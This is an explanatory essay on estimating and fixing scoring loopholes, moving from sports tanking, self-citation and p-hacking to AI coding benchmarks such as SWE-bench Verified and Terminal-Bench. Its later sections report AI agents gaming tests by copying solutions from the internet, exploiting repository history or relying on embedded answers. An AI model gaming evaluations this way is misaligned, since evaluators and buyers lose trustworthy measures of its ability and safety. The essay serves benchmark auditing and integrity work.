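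When entrants have had years to use a loophole, researchers can study real results instead of simulated ones. Teams in the NBA, the North American basketball league, choose new players in an annual draft. The league has traditionally given teams with poor records the best chance of an early pick, so a team that can no longer reach the play-offs may gain by losing deliberately, known as tanking. But tanking is hard to distinguish from ordinary losing, because poor teams lose often anyway and players may also try less hard once the play-offs are out of reach.

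Taylor and Trogdon (2002) separated deliberate losing from ordinary weakness by comparing three seasons with different draft rules. In the 1984–85 season, every team that missed the play-offs had the same chance of the first pick, so losing more games after elimination did not improve a team's chance. According to Csató's literature review, Taylor and Trogdon found that teams were more likely to lose when the rules rewarded losing.

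Suppose eliminated teams win 30% of their remaining games in seasons when losing is rewarded and 36% in seasons when it isn't. Weakness and disappointment affect both figures. If the teams and their opponents are otherwise comparable, the six-point difference estimates the effect of the incentive.

Three seasons are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways. But Price and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern in more data, and Fornwagner (2019) identified a concrete strategy for losing in the National Hockey League, which disappointment alone wouldn't explain.

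The NBA has repeatedly changed its draft lottery to discourage tanking. Sports Illustrated's *NBA Officially Passes new Draft Lottery Changes, Anti-Tanking Rules* judges that the version used from 2019 to 2026 largely worked, though this is a journalist's assessment rather than an estimate. In May 2026, the league's board voted 29 to 1 to replace that version. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) reports that the new lottery takes effect in 2027 and covers 16 teams instead of 14.

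| Teams | Lottery balls each | Chance of first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| Seven others that miss both the play-offs and the play-in | 3 | 8.1% |
| Four play-in teams seeded ninth or tenth | 2 | 5.4% |
| Two losers of the games between seventh and eighth seeds | 1 | 2.7% |

The new rules have reversed the incentive at the bottom of the table, where a team with the third-worst record can improve its chance of the first pick by winning enough games to move up a place. But they have created a smaller incentive to lose in the middle. A team about to finish tenth in its half of the league can raise its chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1% by slipping to eleventh. It would then miss the play-in, a short tournament for the last play-off places, and giving up its chance of reaching the play-offs may be enough to deter it.

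The rules run through 2029, according to the Associated Press' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process* (2026), and the league also gained wider powers to punish tanking. The first season under the new lottery is still in progress, so there are no full-season results to compare with earlier ones. If tanking falls, it will be hard to separate the effect of the new odds from that of the threat of punishment.

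### Deletion and recalculation, for credit already given

#### Author rankings without self-citations

Scientists can raise their own citation counts by citing their earlier papers. Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2019), in *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*, measured how much this matters by ranking scientists with and without self-citations. Their database covers the 100,000 highest-ranked scientists and combines six measures, including total citations and citations to papers on which the scientist was the only author:

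score = sum over six measures of ln(x + 1) / ln(highest x + 1)

Here x is the scientist's value on a measure, so each measure contributes between 0 and 1.

A citation counts as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. If a paper with 12 authors has 102 citations, and 24 of them come from papers written by at least one of the 12, then removing self-citations leaves 78. The same 78 count for all 12 authors, including those who never cited the paper themselves.

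Self-citations made up 12.7% of the median scientist's career citations in the database. Half of the scientists had between 8.6% and 17.7%, but the full range was zero to 93.8%, and 1,085 had more than 40%.

Excluding self-citations moved relatively few scientists far in the rankings. In Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas (2020), *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators*, 4.9% of the scientists in the top 2% of their subfield dropped out of it without self-citations, and only 15 people fell below the top 10%. Boyack's rank among 10,391 scientists in information and library sciences fell from 50th to 52nd.

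The 4.9% is still several thousand people, but many of them may have dropped from just inside the top 2% to just outside it. A university that uses the top 2% as a cut-off would treat them differently even if their scores had barely changed.

The ranking is stable partly because most scientists lose a similar share of their citations and the score uses logarithms. For someone with thousands of citations, deleting 12.7% of them lowers the total-citations part of the score by about 0.011, and deleting half lowers it by about 0.056. If everyone lost the same share, this part of the score would fall almost equally for everyone and their order would stay the same.

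Removing self-citations can still move a few scientists a long way. In a made-up ranking of 100 scientists, total citations run from 10,000 down to 5,050 in steps of 50. Each scientist has 10% self-citations except the one in tenth place, who has 50%. Without self-citations, that scientist falls to 94th, and 84 others move up one place each. The average share of self-citations is only 10.4%, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.97. A reader who saw only those two numbers could conclude that self-citations hardly matter and miss the 84-place fall.

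#### What deletion takes away

Excluding all self-citations also removes those that deserved credit, since researchers often build on their own earlier work and need to cite it. *Author Self-Citation in the General Medicine Literature* notes that a self-citation can guide readers to important research as well as inflate an author's apparent impact. Similarly, counting every flagged run as a failure removes passes that a model would have earned without the loophole.

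The honest share also varies by field. Using 2022 data, Abdalla, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists* that self-citations make up 4.5% of citations in economics and business, 20.9% in physics and astronomy, and 33.4% in the subfield of nuclear and particle physics. Papers in that subfield can have hundreds or thousands of authors, so a later paper on the same subject is likely to share at least one of them. Deleting self-citations would therefore penalise a particle physicist more than an economist, even if neither had tried to inflate a score. Ioannidis and colleagues advise comparing scientists within the same subfield.

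A milder correction deletes only the self-citations above the field's usual share. Suppose a scientist has 10,000 citations, 38% of them self-citations, in a field where 13% is normal. Deleting all the self-citations leaves 6,200 citations. Keeping enough self-citations to make up 13% of the new total leaves about 7,100. This second figure is a better estimate but still a guess, because the scientist may have had good reasons for the other self-citations, and the field's usual share may include some gaming.

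Deleting self-citations can also remove too little. Small groups of authors can cite one another's papers heavily, in what Ioannidis and colleagues call citation farms, and these citations remain if the papers share no authors. The database therefore reports how many citations a scientist receives per citing paper. A high number can point to a citation farm, but it can also mean that people often have good reason to cite several of the scientist's papers together. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the database, says the data may hint at manipulation but that judging it requires caution and other evidence.

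#### A recalculation that wasn't one

Abdalla and colleagues also ranked countries, institutions and academic fields, and say that excluding self-citations changed the rankings dramatically. They report that clinical medicine fell from first to 12th among 20 fields, and physics and astronomy from fourth to 20th.

These falls come from comparing a ranking by total citations with a ranking by the percentage of citations that aren't self-citations. In the second ranking, a small field with few self-citations can place above a huge one. A field could therefore fall many places even if removing self-citations from the totals didn't change its position in the first ranking.

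The paper's figures allow a proper recalculation of the ranking without self-citations. Clinical medicine still has 85.8 million citations, more than four times as many as biomedical research in second place. Physics and astronomy keeps 15.5 million and stays fourth. Only one pair of the 20 fields changes order, because information and communication technologies moves ahead of chemistry into fifth place. Kendall's tau between the original and recalculated rankings is 0.99.

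#### Journals and retracted papers

A journal's impact factor for 2024 is the number of citations that its 2022 and 2023 papers received in 2024, divided by the number of research and review articles it published in those two years. Journals can inflate their impact factors by citing themselves. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, ranks every journal with and without self-citations. Its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) defines the distortion as the percentage shift in rank between the two rankings.

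In the worst cases, Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor instead of publishing the lower figure. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that 20 of roughly 22,000 journals lost their impact factors in 2025. Sixteen had unusually high rates of self-citation. The other four belonged to groups of journals that cited each other unusually often, a pattern that a recalculation without self-citations would have missed.

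One of the four, *Chemical Methodologies*, received 17% of all the citations made by another, *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. Citation counts can reveal an unusual pattern like this but can't explain why it arose. The publisher of *Chemical Methodologies* attributed it to a real overlap in subject matter. Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said its investigation had found no integrity problems and pointed out that Clarivate doesn't accuse journals of wrongdoing when it withholds their impact factors.

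Clarivate also made a broader change in 2025, when it stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers, which journals have formally withdrawn. In *Journal Citation Reports 2025*, Clarivate estimated that retracted papers were involved in about 20,000, or 0.4%, of the more than 4.6 million citations that counted towards impact factors in the previous year's release.

If those citations had been spread evenly, each journal would have lost about 0.4% of its impact factor. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the change affected 1% of journals and that none lost its impact factor as a result, but didn't say how large a shift counted as an effect. Clarivate prints impact factors to one decimal place, so many small shifts wouldn't show.

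The new rule deletes retracted papers' citations but still includes the papers in the count of articles, according to Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* (2025). Suppose a journal published 100 articles that received 300 citations, for an impact factor of 3.0. It later retracts ten articles that received 40 of those citations. Its impact factor falls to 260/100, or 2.6. If Clarivate had also removed the ten articles from the count, it would be 260/90, or 2.9. The rule therefore removes the credit the papers brought and also penalises the journal for publishing them.

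Some of the deleted citations were probably legitimate. Clarivate notes that the reasons for retraction range from honest mistakes to intentional manipulation. A retracted paper may also have cited sound work in other journals for good reasons, and those journals lose the citations too. Clarivate accepted this loss even though the distortion was still small, because retractions are becoming more common and it wanted to act before they could distort impact factors widely.

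### P-hacking and the scientific record

Researchers can also inflate their results by trying several analyses and reporting only the favorable ones, a practice called p-hacking. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 makes a result "statistically significant", which helps it get published.

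In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of p-hacking in open-access papers from PubMed. When researchers study real effects, very small p-values should be more common than those just below 0.05. Some kinds of p-hacking push results barely under that threshold, creating a bump there. Head and colleagues therefore compared how many p-values fell between 0.045 and 0.05 with how many fell between 0.04 and 0.045. In results sections, 54.6% were in the upper range, while they expected no more than half without p-hacking. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread.

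They then asked whether p-hacking changed the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine many studies of the same question. Of 12 sets of results from meta-analyses of sexual selection in animals, only one showed significant signs of p-hacking. That set had 17 p-values in the upper range and seven in the lower, out of 400 significant results. The difference was no longer significant after they removed p-values that the original papers had misreported as below 0.05.

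The ten extra results in the upper range are 2.5% of the 400. If each overstated the effect by 0.4 units and all 400 studies had equal weight, the average would be only 0.01 units too high. Head and colleagues also point out that small studies are the most vulnerable to p-hacking and that meta-analyses give these studies less weight. They conclude that p-hacking probably doesn't drastically alter the scientific consensus drawn from meta-analyses.

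They inferred this from the small size of the bump and did not recalculate any average effects. They suggest testing it directly by randomly deleting as many studies as make up the bump and measuring how much the average changes. This test would still miss any p-hacking that doesn't produce a bump.

Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*, showed that much p-hacking may not produce a bump in p-values just below 0.05. Researchers who measure ten unrelated things, none of which has a real effect, have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. They can then report that result and leave out the rest. In simulations of this practice, unrelated measures produced no bump. Closely related measures did, but even when every simulated study had eight such measures and used p-hacking, an 80% chance of detecting the bump required p-values from about 30,000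 studies.

Bishop and Thompson also read 30 of the psychology papers in Head and colleagues' data. The papers averaged 14 significant p-values each, many of them unrelated to the main hypothesis. Some only confirmed well-known effects to show that the method worked. Bishop and Thompson concluded that comparing the two ranges can't measure the amount of p-hacking.

The bump may be an artefact. Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, noticed that researchers often round p-values to two decimal places, which creates peaks at 0.04 and 0.05. Head and colleagues had left out values of exactly 0.045 and 0.05. Adding the values at 0.045 to the lower range removed the bump, with 20,114 values in that range and 18,132 in the upper one. The bump was also absent when Hartgerink compared the peaks at 0.04 and 0.05. Hartgerink stresses that this doesn't rule out p-hacking, because some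 forms of it leave no bump.

A later study, *Tempest in a teacup* (Gupta and Bosco, 2023), avoided the rounding problem by calculating exact p-values from more than a million correlations in research on organisations. It found p-hacking that was detectable but small. Comparing ranges of p-values near the threshold showed signs of p-hacking in 12 of 18 subsets of the data, but the result was statistically significant in only three of them. The database contains only correlations that researchers reported, so it can't show how many others they calculated and left out.

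## Deciding whether the effect justifies a fix

Once someone has estimated a loophole's effect, the operator has to choose between closing the loophole and living with it. A simple rule compares the expected harm with the cost of the fix:

fix if (probability of a wrong decision × harm from that decision) > cost of the fix

The threshold probability is the cost of the fix divided by the harm from a wrong decision. If a wrong decision would cost $50,000 and the fix would cost $5,000, the fix is worth making when the loophole has more than a 10% chance of causing the wrong decision. The operator should write this threshold down before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify a threshold of 5% or 40% instead.

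### Two cases with a two-point gap

Suppose B leads A by two points on the published leaderboard, and an auditor estimates how much more the loophole inflated B's score than A's. With the loophole closed, A would lead if this differential inflation is more than two points. If the estimate is m, with a standard error of s and normally distributed errors, then

P(swap) = P(Z > (2 − m) / s)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

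| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential inflation | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 1.0 |
| Distance from a swap, in standard errors | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a swap | 0.03% | 31% |
| Expected harm at $50,000 per wrong choice | $17 | $15,400 |
| Worth a $5,000 fix? | No | Yes |
| Worth a $20,000 fix? | No | No |
| Worth a $20,000 fix if ten buyers rely on the ranking? | No | Yes |

The last row matters because the operator usually pays for the fix while the ranking's users bear the harm, so an operator who counts only its own losses will fix too little.

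A fixed harm of $50,000 is a reasonable assumption when the winner gets a prize or contract, but a buyer who picks the wrong model loses less if the two are nearly equal. In case 2, if the order is wrong, B trails A by only 0.64 points on average. If each point is worth $10,000 to the buyer, the expected harm is 0.31 × 0.64 × $10,000, or about $2,000. Even the $5,000 fix isn't worth it for one buyer.

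Price can also matter more than a small gap in scores. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats choosing a software agent as a decision under a budget, where both accuracy and running costs are uncertain. It found costs listed on a leaderboard that differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. A buyer who would choose the cheaper agent either way is unaffected when two adjacent agents swap ranks.

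The calculation treats the two-point gap as exact, which is right for judging whether the loophole changed the order of these particular results. Judging which entrant is better also requires accounting for ordinary noise. If the gap has a standard error of 1.5 points, the chance that A is really better is about 14% in case 1. Closing the loophole and running an equally noisy test should leave that chance at about 13%, so the money would be better spent on more tasks.

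The same arithmetic limits how much to spend on a more precise estimate. In case 2, an operator who knew the exact inflation could skip the $5,000 fix 69% of the time, saving about $3,500 on average. A study that costs more than that isn't worth doing. For a $100 fix, the limit is $69.

### What a fix costs

Rerunning the entrants is often one of the smaller expenses. Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard lists costs of $134 to $2,059 for each of its 17 entries, about $7,500 in total. Dan and colleagues report average model fees of $2.30 to $3 per task for several systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so one pass through its 642 tasks costs roughly $1,500 to $1,900.

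A leaderboard that covers several benchmarks can be expensive to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and studies whether a smaller set of tasks could give the same information. But a subset chosen to preserve a ranking may leave out the tasks that contain the loophole, so an auditor would have to choose one that includes them.

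Expert time can cost more. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $40,000, more than five times the listed cost of all the Terminal-Bench entries. Part of that time went to 45 tasks whose flags the engineers rejected. Of the rejected flags, 26 were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

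#### Comparison over time

Changing a test also makes old and new scores harder to compare. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) faced this problem when it revised a long-running school test. NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* describes how the agency randomly assigned students to the original or revised version. Because the groups were comparable, NCES could attribute differences in results solely to the revised version's inclusion of students who needed special arrangements, and could continue the trend line.

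AI testers can give the same model both versions, since it doesn't normally remember the first test when it takes the second. The 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions of Terminal-Bench give a conversion line:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

The conversion turns an old score of 60 into 64.5. But it is unreliable for a single entrant, because Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored more than seven points above the conversion line. Carrying old scores forward is no better, because their errors carry over too, as happened when FIFA changed its ranking formula.

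Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, accepted a break in its series of results. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly. The group re-tested key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards.

#### Honest work and new faults

CAISI found several legitimate uses of the internet in its tests besides installing software. On security challenges, agents consulted documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database. CAISI therefore allows software installation and a list of approved sites in its cyber tests, while its coding tests now run fully offline.

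Repairs can also introduce new loopholes. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench fixed only the symptom, for example by loosening a test that had rejected a good answer until it accepted that answer. The loosened test can then accept bad answers as well.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required details or features the instructions didn't mention.

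That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. If memorised material explains all 31, it added about six points to the model's score, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the inflation or a corrected ranking, but these figures are enough to show that the benchmark could no longer measure progress among the top models.

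OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In July, it published an audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The move to SWE-Bench Pro brought some benefit, since OpenAI found much less sign of leaked training data in it and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But developers then spent about five months with a recommended benchmark whose faults were unknown, because it had not yet had an audit comparable to the old one's. The work of retiring a test should include auditing its successor before anyone recommends it.

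In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against this habit of "retire-and-replace". They studied CORE-Bench Hard, on which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, many of which would have been hard to notice before agents became strong enough to reach them. They repaired the benchmark and argue that it remains useful for comparing agents' cost and reliability.

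The repaired version is less useful for ranking agents by accuracy, because the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has the same problem. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 99.4% to 99.1%, a difference of two tasks, and even a subset of 51 hard tasks can't separate the top four systems. Picking a winner among the leaders requires a harder test, however well the repair worked.

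### The case for fixing at once

Some people would close every known loophole without estimating its effect, and they have good arguments. One is that more entrants may use a loophole once they know about it. The differential inflation in case 1 would need to grow only fivefold to reach the 1.5 points of case 2, and the earlier results for Claude Opus show that a loophole's effect can grow by more than that between model generations. NIST also warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

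An estimate goes out of date, but the operator can repeat it whenever a strong new model enters and set in advance the rate of use that would trigger a fix. Use of the loophole won't necessarily grow, since Claude Opus 5 seems to have looked up answers less often than its predecessor. If stronger models find new loopholes, closing today's won't stop them, so the money for a fix may do more good spent on regular audits.

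The argument for fixing a loophole without studying it first is stronger when the fix is easy. Adams and colleagues describe the repository history that inflated their model's score as easy to find and fix. Studying such a loophole could easily take more work than removing it. However, a simple fix can require more work than it first appears to. The researchers' agents went on to find the same answers elsewhere, and even a one-line change can require re-running every old entry to keep the scores comparable.

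Tolerating cheating may damage trust in a ranking even if the order is right. Honest developers may conclude that they are at a disadvantage and start using the loophole themselves. But an operator can stop giving credit for exploits without changing the test, and can publish the estimate of the loophole's effect so that others can check it. A rushed fix that blocks honest work, or a false accusation against an entrant, would also damage trust.

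These arguments justify an immediate fix when a loophole has no honest use and is simple to close. They are strongest for a new benchmark, because each result published before the fix adds to the work of re-running entrants later. When a fix would restrict honest work or require repairs that take a lot of effort, the estimate should come first.

### Stricter rules for safety thresholds

Inflation that all entrants share doesn't affect a ranking, but it can move them all across a safety threshold. After the Terminal-Bench repairs, the ranking stayed largely the same, but one agent's score rose by 12.1 points. That agent would have been below any threshold in that range before the repairs and above it afterward.

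Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 50 or more on a test of a dangerous skill. One model scores 53, and a loophole has inflated every score by an estimated 5 points, with a standard error of 2. This doesn't change the ranking, but there is an 84% chance that the model would have scored below 50 without the loophole.

The developer still shouldn't drop the safeguards if leaving a dangerous model without them is much more harmful than adding them needlessly. If it is 20 times as harmful, the developer should add them whenever the chance of a true score of 50 or more exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Here the chance is 16%. When ranking two products, the two possible mistakes rarely differ this much in harm.

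For the same reason, a fix that also blocks honest work is riskier here than in a ranking. If the threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds on a score, the developer should assume the model is above the threshold until better evidence is available.

The bounds may be too unreliable for this, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an estimate of inflation from one set-up may not apply to another.

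### Choosing a response

Closing the loophole is only one of several responses.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and monitor | A swap is very unlikely and no score is near a safety threshold | Use may grow between checks |
| Publish both scores | People use the results for different decisions | Readers may quote only the score they prefer |
| Re-score | Run records exist and the flags are reliable | Someone must guess how many flagged passes were deserved |
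| Remove an entry | The submitter altered the test or supplied answers | It is unfair if others did the same unnoticed |
| Patch the test | A swap is likely and the repair is affordable | Old scores may no longer be comparable |
| Retire the test | Faults are widespread or leaked answers can't be removed | The replacement may have faults of its own |

Epoch AI left a small problem alone, though it concerned faulty tasks rather than a loophole. It excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points. On another leaderboard's results, leaving out the same tasks would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch AI reports both figures and keeps the 484-task version.

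When exploits are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs by hand. When they are common, it suggests building an AI judge into the scoring and marking the affected runs as failures. Discarding runs can leave an entrant with an easier test (see the section on re-scoring), so even a few discarded runs may matter when scores are close.

#### Terminal-Bench's integrity rules

Terminal-Bench combines several of these responses. Its rules for the version 2.0 leaderboard require a run record for every passing attempt, and an AI judge reads each record. If a model exploited a loophole, for example by finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about particular tasks, the operators remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. Submitters can challenge a finding,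 and the operators plan to publish the judge so that people can check their entries before submitting them.

The distinction between the model's conduct and the submitter's explains the different penalties in past cases:

- **OB-1, first case.** Its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had changed the time limit to 30 minutes for every task, which gave the agent more time on 75 tasks and less on three. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the operators believed this was an honest mistake and replaced the score with a footnote. OB-1 regained first place after a new submission with the correct limits.
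- **OB-1, second case.** The operators later removed the agent because its software contained encrypted solutions. Its developer apologised.
- **Pilot.** This agent, from QuantFlow, had received the test files during set-up. The company called it an accident, and the operators removed the entry but invited a new one.
- **ForgeCode.** In several attempts, the agent had copied a solution from the internet into its own instructions. The operators set those attempts to zero and kept the entry.

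OB-1's first case shows why a re-run is the fairest remedy when possible. The altered limits had made the score invalid, but the agent didn't need them to rank first.

The rules also depend on the judge's accuracy. Harbor, the software framework that runs Terminal-Bench, hosts 1,000 labelled attempts for testing such judges, but only 154 are clean. A judge that flagged none of the clean attempts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.9%, at 95% confidence. If real exploits occur in only 0.3% of attempts, most of its flags could be wrong, so the right to challenge them is essential.

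### Checking the fix and reporting it

A repaired test should accept correct work and reject everything else. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty submission fails every task. When a task's instructions were edited, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve it from the new text. An operator closing a loophole should also repeat the known exploit and confirm that it no longer earns credit.

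Some of this can run automatically. Buchanan and colleagues built a check that sets up a task from scratch and runs its reference solution whenever someone proposes a change. Their AI auditor can suggest repairs but can't make them. That limit seems wise, since the auditor flagged about 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and about 43% of the tasks it flagged were not repaired.

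Next, the operator should compare the result with the forecast. In case 2, the auditor expected B to lose 1.5 points more than A, so a five-point difference would be a reason to read the newly failed runs.

The report should give the version and date of the test, the rules on internet access, and the time and memory limits. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered this only by reading run records the others had posted. The report should also give the number of runs reviewed and flagged, the detector's error rates, each entrant's score with the loophole open and closed, the margins of error, the results of rerunning the original test unchanged, and the threshold the operator set beforehand.

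Later changes belong in a public log. Epoch AI gives each change in its log a date and a version number, and usually states whether it expects scores to change. CAISI recommends publishing the run records too, or those for a representative subset of tasks if the rest must stay secret. Because SWE-bench's run records were public, outsiders could assess the effect of the repository-history loophole after it was discovered.
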